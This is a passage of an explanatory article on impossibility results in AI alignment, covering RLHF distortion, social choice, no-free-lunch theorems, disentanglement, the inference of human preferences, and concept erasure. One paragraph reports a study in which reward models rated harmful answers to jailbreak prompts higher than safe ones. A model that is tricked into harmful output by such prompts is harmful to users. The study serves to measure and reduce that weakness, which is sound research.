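Suppose β is 5, and 19 per cent of people value response X at 1 and response Y at 0. The other 81 per cent value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. X is worth 0.19 on average and Y only 0.081, but X wins 49 per cent of comparisons, so RLHF trains the model to give Y. People then get less than half the value they would get from X on average.

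The noise in people's choices actually helps here. If everyone always picked the response they valued more, X would win only 19 per cent of comparisons, and a slight preference would count as much as a strong one. But noise does not remove the problem. When each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5.

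The main alternative that Gölz and colleagues examine is *Nash learning from human feedback*, introduced by Google DeepMind. It trains two chatbots, each to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. Without limits on how far training can change the chatbot, the method matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks responses at random with probabilities that no rival can beat on average. The table gives the distortion of each method for large β.

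| Method | Chatbot can change freely | Chatbot must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between about β and a multiple of β² | can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

Developers normally keep the chatbot close to the original, so the right-hand column is more relevant, and Nash learning does much better there. These are worst-case results, however, and do not show that real users lose this much.

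Nash learning can also disadvantage a minority, which an average can hide. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries because RLHF can fail to choose the option that most people rank first. The lottery gives each option in Condorcet's three-way cycle a one-third chance, but when one response beats all the others, it always picks that response. With the earlier groups of 51 and 49 per cent, it would produce A every time, even though the 49 per cent like A least. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the study of distortion to groups.

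### Did the theorem redirect research usefully?

On balance, Arrow's theorem has steered alignment research, though mostly by introducing researchers to social choice theory, the field Arrow founded. In Interconnects' *reinventing llm alignment*, an RLHF researcher admits to not having known that whole subfields of economics, such as social choice theory, studied the same problems. The researcher was then invited to a workshop on the subject in December 2023. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) points out that Arrow's theorem prompted a huge literature on weakening its conditions, and urges developers to use what social choice theorists have learned.

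The most informative results since then do not depend on Arrow's theorem. The link to the Borda count, the failures of unanimity and the distortion bounds each have their own proof, and each identifies something developers could change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one such change. They trained reward models on comparisons that labellers had made by two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful response higher in 25 per cent of pairs. Another model predicted a range of possible scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced the rate to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The researchers had relabelled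 half of the data using the other standard to make the conflict between the two clearer, so the benefit on ordinary data may be smaller.

Two papers from 2026 continue in this constructive direction. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies how to secure such guarantees while training by minimising a loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) builds on Ge and colleagues' setting and shows that maximising welfare there is a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. It also shows that a single model can have the same expected effect on people as drawing one person's ballot at random. Developers may be slow to adopt such methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between social choice and alternatives to RLHF as not yet settled practice.

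The survey also raises a problem that no voting rule can solve. Arrow's theorem takes the set of voters as given, but in RLHF the voters are labellers chosen by the developer. If those labellers are contractors who do not represent the public, the chatbot learns a combination of their preferences rather than society's. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, probably because labour costs less in those countries.

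## What do the no-free-lunch theorems say about real learning problems?

A reward model is useful only if it generalises beyond its training data. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that no learning method generalises better than any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. This doesn't rule out one method generalising better than another on particular problems, and almost all the problems in the average have no pattern to learn.

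### The theorems and a small case

In *supervised learning*, a method uses labelled examples to predict the labels of new cases. Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that all methods have the same average error on cases outside their training data, if every possible labelling gets equal weight and each prediction counts as either right or wrong. Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between methods, tests each on examples held back from training and keeps the best. It follows from Wolpert's result that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst, does just as well on this average.

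Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the proof with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried five kinds and found them all tasty. Each of the other three may be tasty (T) or not (N), so there are eight possible combinations. For each combination, the table shows how many of the untried kinds each of three predictions gets right.

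| True labels of the unseen kinds | Prediction TTT | Prediction NNN | Prediction TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each unseen kind is tasty in four of the eight rows, so any guess about it is right in four. Any set of guesses about the three unseen kinds therefore averages 3 × ½ = 1.5 correct. The calculation doesn't use the five known labels, so the result would be the same whatever they were.

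Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about search, in which an algorithm tries candidates one at a time, looking for a high score. Let f be the function that gives each candidate its score, and let y₁, …, yₘ be the scores of the first m different candidates the algorithm tries. For any two algorithms A and B,

Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, A) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, B)

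where both sums run over every possible f. Across all problems, then, the two algorithms are equally likely to meet any given run of scores. An algorithm that always moves to a better neighbouring candidate finds high scores no faster, on average, than one that always moves to a worse neighbour.

### What the uniform average includes

The figure of 1.5 depends on giving the eight rows equal weight. If the first row instead has a probability of one half and the other seven share the rest equally, the prediction TTT averages 2.14 correct answers and NNN averages 0.86.

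Assigning equal weights means assuming that known cases reveal nothing about unknown ones, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance. Someone who had enjoyed a million kinds of oatmeal would still have to assume a 50% chance of enjoying the next kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early critique of the theorem that calls this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

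Almost all the labellings in the average are also patternless. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of labels is the length of the shortest program that prints it. There are 2^n strings of n yes-or-no labels, but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, and each program prints at most one string. The share of strings that a program can shorten by k bits or more is therefore less than 2^(1−k). For k = 21, that is less than one in a million, however long the strings are.

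In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the theorems are not an argument for assuming a uniform distribution, and describes that distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms. But Wolpert adds that arguments that the real world is non-uniform "do not, by themselves, establish anything whatsoever" about which search algorithm to use. This is fair, because a world that favoured the bottom row of the table would also be non-uniform, and the perverse prediction would do best there. To explain why a method works, researchers have to show that its *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data over others, suits the problems it is used on.

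### Do real data and neural networks favour simple patterns?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues offer evidence of such a match in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023). They first show that the labels in real datasets can be compressed, which is almost never possible with random labels. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent, a computer can store that label in about 0.15 bits, whereas a yes-or-no label normally needs 1 bit. For two standard collections of labelled photographs, the compressed labels took up far less space than the originals, even counting the model and the decompression code. Most of the tabular datasets they tried also compressed well.

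They then tested whether neural networks share the preference for simple patterns. In one experiment, they turned each row of several data tables, such as one on airline delays, into a small image with one pixel per column. They trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for columns in a table, yet the networks still predicted well.

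In another experiment, they measured the probabilities that GPT-3, an early large language model, gave to number sequences produced by short formulas. For instance, the formula (2 + i) × i produces the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability of a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also generated sequences of two symbols with untrained copies of GPT-2, an older model, with random parameters. These networks already favoured repetitive sequences, and training strengthened the tendency, so some of the bias comes from the networks' design. This evidence is limited because repetition is only one kind of simplicity. People also tend to publish datasets in which something is predictable, so published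 data may be more regular than the average problem.

A deeper difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, note that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. Their example is an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 18. The function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same data and gives f(0) = 9.

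Past success with simple rules cannot prove that the first guess is better, because generalising from past problems to the next one is itself a learning problem, and the theorem applies to it too. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same argument about evolution. If the first organisms had computed functions drawn with equal probability from all possible functions, the survivors of natural selection would have done no better than chance on the next challenge. They suggest that life began with a useful bias, because simple molecular mechanisms form more easily than complicated ones.

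The theorems are thus a version of David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that logic alone cannot show that the future will resemble the past. That argument applies to all reasoning from experience, including all of science, so it is no special reason to doubt machine learning.

### Guarantees relative to a set of assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the theorems describe learning methods too narrowly, as rules that take only data as input. Many standard methods also need a model class, a set of candidate classifiers that the user chooses and that represents the user's assumptions. Theorists can then work out how a method will perform compared with the best classifier in the class.

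The simplest such method picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on n training examples. Suppose the class F contains |F| classifiers, and the examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases. The method's expected error rate is then higher than that of the best classifier in F by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n).

Suppose a method chooses among a million classifiers by picking the one with the fewest errors on 10,000 examples. Its error rate will be at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best of the million. A method that picks the one with the *most* errors will be within 2.6 points of the worst, so there is good reason to prefer the first method.

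This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. In a patternless world with very many possible inputs, nearly every classifier is wrong about half the time. The best and worst classifiers in F are then almost equally bad, so both guarantees hold but are useless. When F contains a good classifier, the first method finds one nearly as good. Whether F contains one depends on the user's assumptions, which the guarantee does not justify.

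Wolpert objects that such guarantees average over possible training sets and count cases the method has already seen. Someone using the method has one particular training set and wants to know how the method will do on unseen cases, and the guarantees can show this only with an added assumption about which problems are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert's own claim, that all methods are equivalent, also needs such an assumption, and that he has not justified his assumption that all problems are equally likely.

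A weaker no-free-lunch theorem holds without averaging over problems. For any method that uses only data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another method does well. This is a worst-case result, and its textbook version applies when the training data cover too few of the possible inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that the textbook version no longer holds if the inputs people actually encounter are concentrated in a small part of the possible range, because much less training data is then enough. A version adjusted for this concentration still holds.

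### The argument against general-purpose AI

Goldblum and colleagues cite papers from 1999 onwards that used the theorems to argue for methods tailored to each problem, which a practitioner would choose after inspecting the data. The field has mostly moved towards general-purpose methods instead. Neural networks replaced hand-designed systems for recognising images and modelling language, and a single network design, the transformer, now handles images, text and tables.

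Software can also do much of the practitioner's work of choosing a model. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and kept the best one, its error rate on new cases from the same source would, with 99 per cent probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate.

People now use the theorems to argue that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are therefore overblown. AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* describes this argument. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that there is no "general learning" without a particular distribution of tasks. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a system that learns every task anyone cares about and fails only on patternless ones. Such a system could be as useful, or as dangerous, as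 people expect AGI to be.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite the theorem to argue that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. The theorem does not support this, because it allows one system to beat all others at both tasks as long as it does worse on other problems, which may never come up in practice.

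Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources is better. Training on several tasks can make a model worse at each of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. How often this happens is an empirical question, and they accept that one system can specialise internally by sending different inputs to different parts of itself. They also propose their own goal, a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task, which many people would call AGI.

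Yann LeCun, one of the paper's co-authors, had already argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that human intelligence only seems general because people cannot see how specialised it is. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but replied that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both positions are compatible with the theorem, which does not establish how broad a practical system can be.

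Existing systems are already broad. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says current models are strong at code and mathematics. He would probably have called them AGI seven years earlier, but thinks they still can't learn from experience. Anyone who took the theorem as a reason to expect general-purpose learners to fail was misled. There is less evidence that the theorem delayed the development of these learners, since the researchers who built them went ahead anyway.

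### A related theorem about hidden factors

A theorem about *disentanglement* had a clearer effect on research. Suppose each picture in a collection shows a disc, and the discs differ in size and brightness. A disentangled representation describes each picture with one number for the disc's size and another for its brightness, which makes a model easier to interpret and control. Many researchers hoped to learn such representations from unlabelled pictures, mainly by training models to make these numbers statistically independent.

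Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without inductive biases about both the models and the data. The disc example shows why. Let s and b stand for size and brightness, measured so that they are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

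These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a program that starts from u and v can produce exactly the same pictures, equally often, as one that starts from s and b. But changing only the size of a disc changes both u and v. It is impossible to tell from unlabelled pictures alone, however many there are, which pair is the real one, just as different combinations of goals and mistakes can explain the same human behaviour. The theorem shows that infinitely many descriptions that mix the factors in this way also exist for other distributions of independent factors.

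Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They used six methods, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. Because they knew the true factors, they could score how well each model had separated them. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in scores, method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the seed. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. When they chose the best settings on one dataset and tried them on another, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 59 per cent of the time.

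The theorem alone would probably have changed little. Researchers had known since 1999 that a closely related problem has no unique solution, and work on unsupervised disentanglement had grown anyway. Locatello and colleagues say that their theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. Their experiments showed that the leading methods did not reliably exploit such structure.

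They recommended trying weak supervision, which gives a model hints that are easier to collect than full labels. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), Shu, Chen and colleagues report that doubts about unsupervised methods had "spurred a shift" in this direction, and they give a theory of which hints guarantee which results. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (2019), Chen and Batmanghelich have users say whether two items are alike in some respect. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors, without telling the model which ones.

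Such pairs help because they make it possible to tell which of the two descriptions of the discs is the true one. If two discs have the same size but different brightness, only b changes in the true description, whereas both u and v change in the scrambled one. Over many pairs, fewer numbers change in the true description.

Other researchers studied when hidden factors are *identifiable*, meaning that the data determine them apart from harmless differences such as their order. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes work that identifies the factors using an extra observed variable that affects their distribution, which can be as simple as the time of each observation. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) groups recordings of the same physical system, which share all its hidden properties and differ only in their starting conditions. It presents this grouping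 as a way around Locatello and colleagues' theorem.

Critics often say that the theorem's assumptions leave out structure found in real data. The theorem treats pictures as isolated samples, although video frames come in order, and it allows any relationship between factors and pictures, however strange. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that statistical independence is too weak a definition of a factor. It proves that a model can recover the factors without labels if each changes the data in a direction at right angles to the others.

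In the disc example, this condition can rule out the scrambled description. Suppose the effects of s and b on the pixels are at right angles and size has the larger effect. The effects of u and v are then not at right angles. The condition is an inductive bias of the kind Locatello and colleagues said was necessary, so this is consistent with their result. Experiments are needed to test whether real photographs and videos satisfy the condition.

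## Can a machine infer what people want if people are irrational?

A person's behaviour also depends on two hidden factors, what they want and how well they pursue it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses behaviour to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. With this function, a machine can pursue the same goal in new situations and may do so better than the person it observed, whereas a machine that only imitates people also copies their mistakes.

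Most methods for inferring what people want assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. But people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that assumed the student was rational might conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep. To avoid this error, the machine has to know how the student plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate how people plan from what they want.

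### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns wants into actions. Formally, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, which gives an action for every situation. A planner-reward pair (p, R) fits a person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows.

Suppose someone who is offered cake or salad always takes cake. At least three pairs fit.

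| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Cake |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Salad |
| Takes cake out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

The habitual planner would fit any other reward function equally well, because it ignores rewards. Such a planner exists for any behaviour, which is enough to prove the theorem. Observing the person for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation.

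If the helper serves cake to someone who wanted salad, that person loses 2 points. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, whichever of the first two rows is true. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if any reward might be the true one, no strategy can guarantee an expected loss smaller than half the worst possible loss, so the coin toss gives the best possible guarantee.

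### Does preferring simple explanations help?

The person who hates cake and always picks what they like least seems contrived. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, a preference for simplicity might therefore rescue the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

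- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's rewards multiplied by −1.

Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for π. Another wraps π in a degenerate pair. If these instructions add at most c bits, and K is complexity, then

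K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the true pair also changes its complexity by at most c. In a program, the instruction "maximise the benefit" is about as long as "minimise the loss".

The constant c depends on the programming language, because program length does. The proof covers languages in which the wrapping and reversing instructions are short, which includes ordinary programming languages. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the proof fails in a language designed to favour the true pair, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

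The inequality shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is more complex than they are. They argue mainly that the true pair contains information about bias that behaviour doesn't determine. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would have to specify how much of each bid was a mistake. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so picking one answer adds information.

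This argument is weaker than the proof. A complicated pair can be the shortest description of the behaviour it produces. A chess program, for example, is far shorter than a list of its moves in every possible position, and it consists of a planner (the search) and a reward (winning). If human minds work like this, the degenerate pairs are slightly longer than the true one, because they have to contain it. That slight difference can be decisive, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A gap of 20 bits would favour the true pair by about a million to one.

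On the other hand, the brain may have no separate component that stores goals. The result is most robust for the reversed pair, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want. The chess argument doesn't rule out that pair, because it is about as short as the true one.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the problem remains when the measure includes a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but someone could get around this requirement by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

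### How much does a machine have to assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible or what counts as reasonable behaviour. It cannot learn these from observation. They call this "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

The modest assumption that people get what they want more often than what they hate is enough to choose between the first two rows of the cake table, but it is not enough to identify someone's particular biases.

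Shah and colleagues tested how much more. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added either the assumption that the person is close to rational or knowledge of the person's goals in some of the tasks. They used 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around small grids: one rational and five biased, such as short-sighted or overconfident, each with and without random noise. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the agents planned, then used it to infer rewards. The table shows how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 agents.

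| What the method assumes about the agents | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| They are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| They are rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| They are close to rational, and the network can learn how they differ | 86.4% |
| Their goals are known in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Only that they all plan in the same way across tasks | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. That version also predicted behaviour best. In new grids it predicted 72 per cent of a rational agent's moves, against 64 per cent for the version that started from near-rationality. Predicting people well is therefore poor evidence of knowing what they want. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about current systems that extract "values" from people's comparisons, and recommends checking the labels with the people concerned.

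Learning biases could make the results worse, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that treated everyone as rational, the average score for the five biased agents without noise was 95 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the method that knew some goals. But the exact planner scored only 9 per cent for two of the noisy agents.

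Later work has largely overcome this drawback. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. Their method scores close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test, and it works in simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations are very poor. However, new behaviour must resemble the training examples, and somebody has to supply the correct rewards for those examples. Supplying them is easy when an experimenter has told people what to do, but much harder when the rewards are meant to capture what people want from life.

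Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, when actions can vary continuously, even tiny errors in the model of human behaviour can cause almost unlimited errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out which errors each standard model can tolerate.

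If a machine has an accurate model of a person's bias, the bias can even help it infer what the person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so their path doesn't show which reward that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their path does show it.

### Which ambiguities change decisions?

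Even when a machine knows exactly how someone plans, several reward functions may fit that person's behavior. Economists studying people's choices over time have the same problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces proofs of it back to 1993. Economists deal with it by adding restrictions, such as assuming that a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, which lets them infer the player's beliefs.

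Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards each kind of data leaves open, and when the difference matters. One harmless ambiguity replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where action a leads from situation s to situation s′, Φ attaches a number to each situation, and γ discounts future rewards. Ignoring the discount, this is like paying travellers £5 to enter a city and charging them £5 to leave. Anyone who passes through ends up with the same total, so the best route does not change.

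Another ambiguity matters only when the environment changes. Suppose that pressing a button leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for X and 0 for Y average 5, and so do rewards of 0 for X and 10 for Y. Behaviour depends only on the average, so the machine cannot infer from it which set of rewards is right. If the machine then moves to an environment where the button produces X nine times in ten, the average reward for pressing it is 9 under the first set and 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour in the original environment can leave the inferred reward almost unconstrained wherever the new probabilities differ from the old.

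Asking people to compare options can help reveal what they want. In Skalse and colleagues' model, noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of everything that can happen, given unlimited data and a known pattern of noise. Observing people in several environments also helps. Neither method can rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair of planner and reward, because someone whose planner is reversed would also give reversed answers.

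### Learning values from text and speech

Speech is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem formally covers it. Someone who says "I love cake" might be honest, or might hate cake but perversely choose it and praise it anyway. Ruling out the second possibility requires a normative assumption few would object to, that people usually mean what they say. The theorem applies only to systems that rely on behaviour and simplicity alone, and no practical system does. RLHF, for instance, assumes that people tend to choose the response they value more.

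The theorem also excludes evidence about how people reach decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker while holding a strong hand. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and judge from his confidence that she will lose. She calls in both cases, but examining her decision procedure could show whether she considered the cards or Bob's manner. An observer would first have to know what the parts of that procedure represent, which is hard to work out for a brain.

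Armstrong later suggested, in *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, that language models already contain many of the missing normative assumptions. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, so a model trained on it can turn a description of behaviour into a description of goals. Someone must still make sure the descriptions match the world. In a similar effort by economists, *Revealing life preferences through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explores whether language models can reveal people's preferences about life outcomes that surveys struggle to measure.

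*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether language models infer a user's values or only the superficial features of the user's choices. It showed nine models up to 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a moral value always appeared with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose a formally worded option that avoided harm over an informally worded one that promoted justice. The models then had to predict the user's choice after the features were swapped, so that the option avoiding harm was now the informal one. They chose the option that matched the user's value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Telling them to follow the value helped, but they still did worse than chance.

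The examples fit both readings equally well, so the models' interpretation was consistent with the data. A user who always chose formal language may care about formality. But the result shows that a model trained on a great deal of text about human values can still make default assumptions that differ from those its designers want. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Other critics doubt that people can tell a machine enough about their values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people can communicate only some of their values, and that the rest are hard to predict because they depend so much on context. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that written values lack the structure needed for reliable moral reasoning, and that developers cannot check whether a model has supplied the missing structure correctly. Both problems are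 serious, but they concern incomplete evidence and would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational.

### What the theorem changed

The theorem steered research on value learning in a good direction, though its influence was modest. It discouraged researchers from trying to learn goals and biases together without assumptions, and Shah and colleagues chose their assumptions specifically to avoid the impossibility result. They also credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with making the same basic point in 2015, so the idea did not depend on the formal proof. Researchers are still looking for strong enough assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still learning how to get what they want, and prove guarantees for some methods and impossibility in other cases.

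*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Treating recorded preferences as values is a normative assumption, and the theorem gives researchers a reason to state and defend it.

The same difficulty arises when people try to infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the work on partial identifiability to an AI's beliefs about how the world works. It examines which actions the system might take in a new situation under any explanation that fits the behaviour already observed, rather than trying to find the one true explanation.

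## How much information survives when a concept is erased from a model's representations?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called *representations*, which later parts of the model or other programs take as input. *Concept erasure* changes these representations so that nobody can read a chosen attribute from them. For example, a company that screens job applications with software might erase gender so that the software cannot use it. Researchers also erase a concept to find out whether a model was relying on it.

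Removing an attribute usually removes other information too. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives an upper bound on how much of that other information can survive. The bound is correct, but in most realistic cases it is too high to explain the losses researchers observe.

### The bound

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If eight representations are equally likely, it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of them, so the *entropy* of the representation X, written H(X), is 3 bits. H(X|A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning the attribute A. The *mutual information* I(Z;X) is the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X.

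Let Z be the representation after erasure. Erasure is perfect if I(Z;A) = 0. The bound then follows in three lines:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X)

= I(Z;X|A)

≤ H(X|A).

The first line is an identity that holds for any three variables. In the second, I(Z;A) is zero because erasure is perfect, and I(Z;A|X) is zero because the eraser takes only X as input, so Z adds no information about A once X is known. The last line holds because the information a variable provides about X cannot exceed the uncertainty about X.

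Suppose there are eight equally likely representations, four used only for women and four only for men. An eraser can label the women's four a, b, c and d, and use the same four labels for the men's. A label then gives no information about gender, but it narrows the eight possibilities to two. It therefore keeps 2 of the original 3 bits, which equals H(X|A).

For a representation X and an attribute A, H(X) − H(X|A) = I(A;X), so the bound implies only that erasure must remove at least as much information as the representation contained about the attribute. For an attribute with two values, that minimum is never more than 1 bit. With a million equally likely representations, half for each gender, 18.9 of 19.9 bits could survive, and the lost bit is the information about gender.

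Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say an eraser can reach the bound when one group's list of probabilities is a reordering of the other's, as in the example, and that it falls short when the lists differ. This is true only if each representation always gets the same label. Suppose one group has two representations with probabilities of ½ and ½, and the other has two with probabilities of ¼ and ¾. An eraser can use four labels and choose among them at random:

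| Representation | Probability within its group | Labels, chosen with equal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first | ½ | a or b |
| Group 1, second | ½ | c or d |
| Group 2, first | ¼ | a |
| Group 2, second | ¾ | b, c or d |

Every label has a probability of ¼ in both groups, so the label gives no information about the group. But anyone who knows the group can work out the representation from the label. If the groups are equally large, the labels keep 0.91 bits of information, which again equals H(X|A).

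### When groups share representations

Both examples also assume that no representation occurs in both groups. The bound can be derived without this assumption, but an eraser may need it to reach the bound. Suppose there are only three representations, and all three occur in each of two equally large groups.

| Representation | Probability in group 1 | Probability in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
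| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

H(X|A) is 1.30 bits, so the bound allows that much to survive. To see what an eraser can actually keep, take any label and let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the chances that it gives this label to representations 1, 2 and 3. The label is equally common in both groups only if

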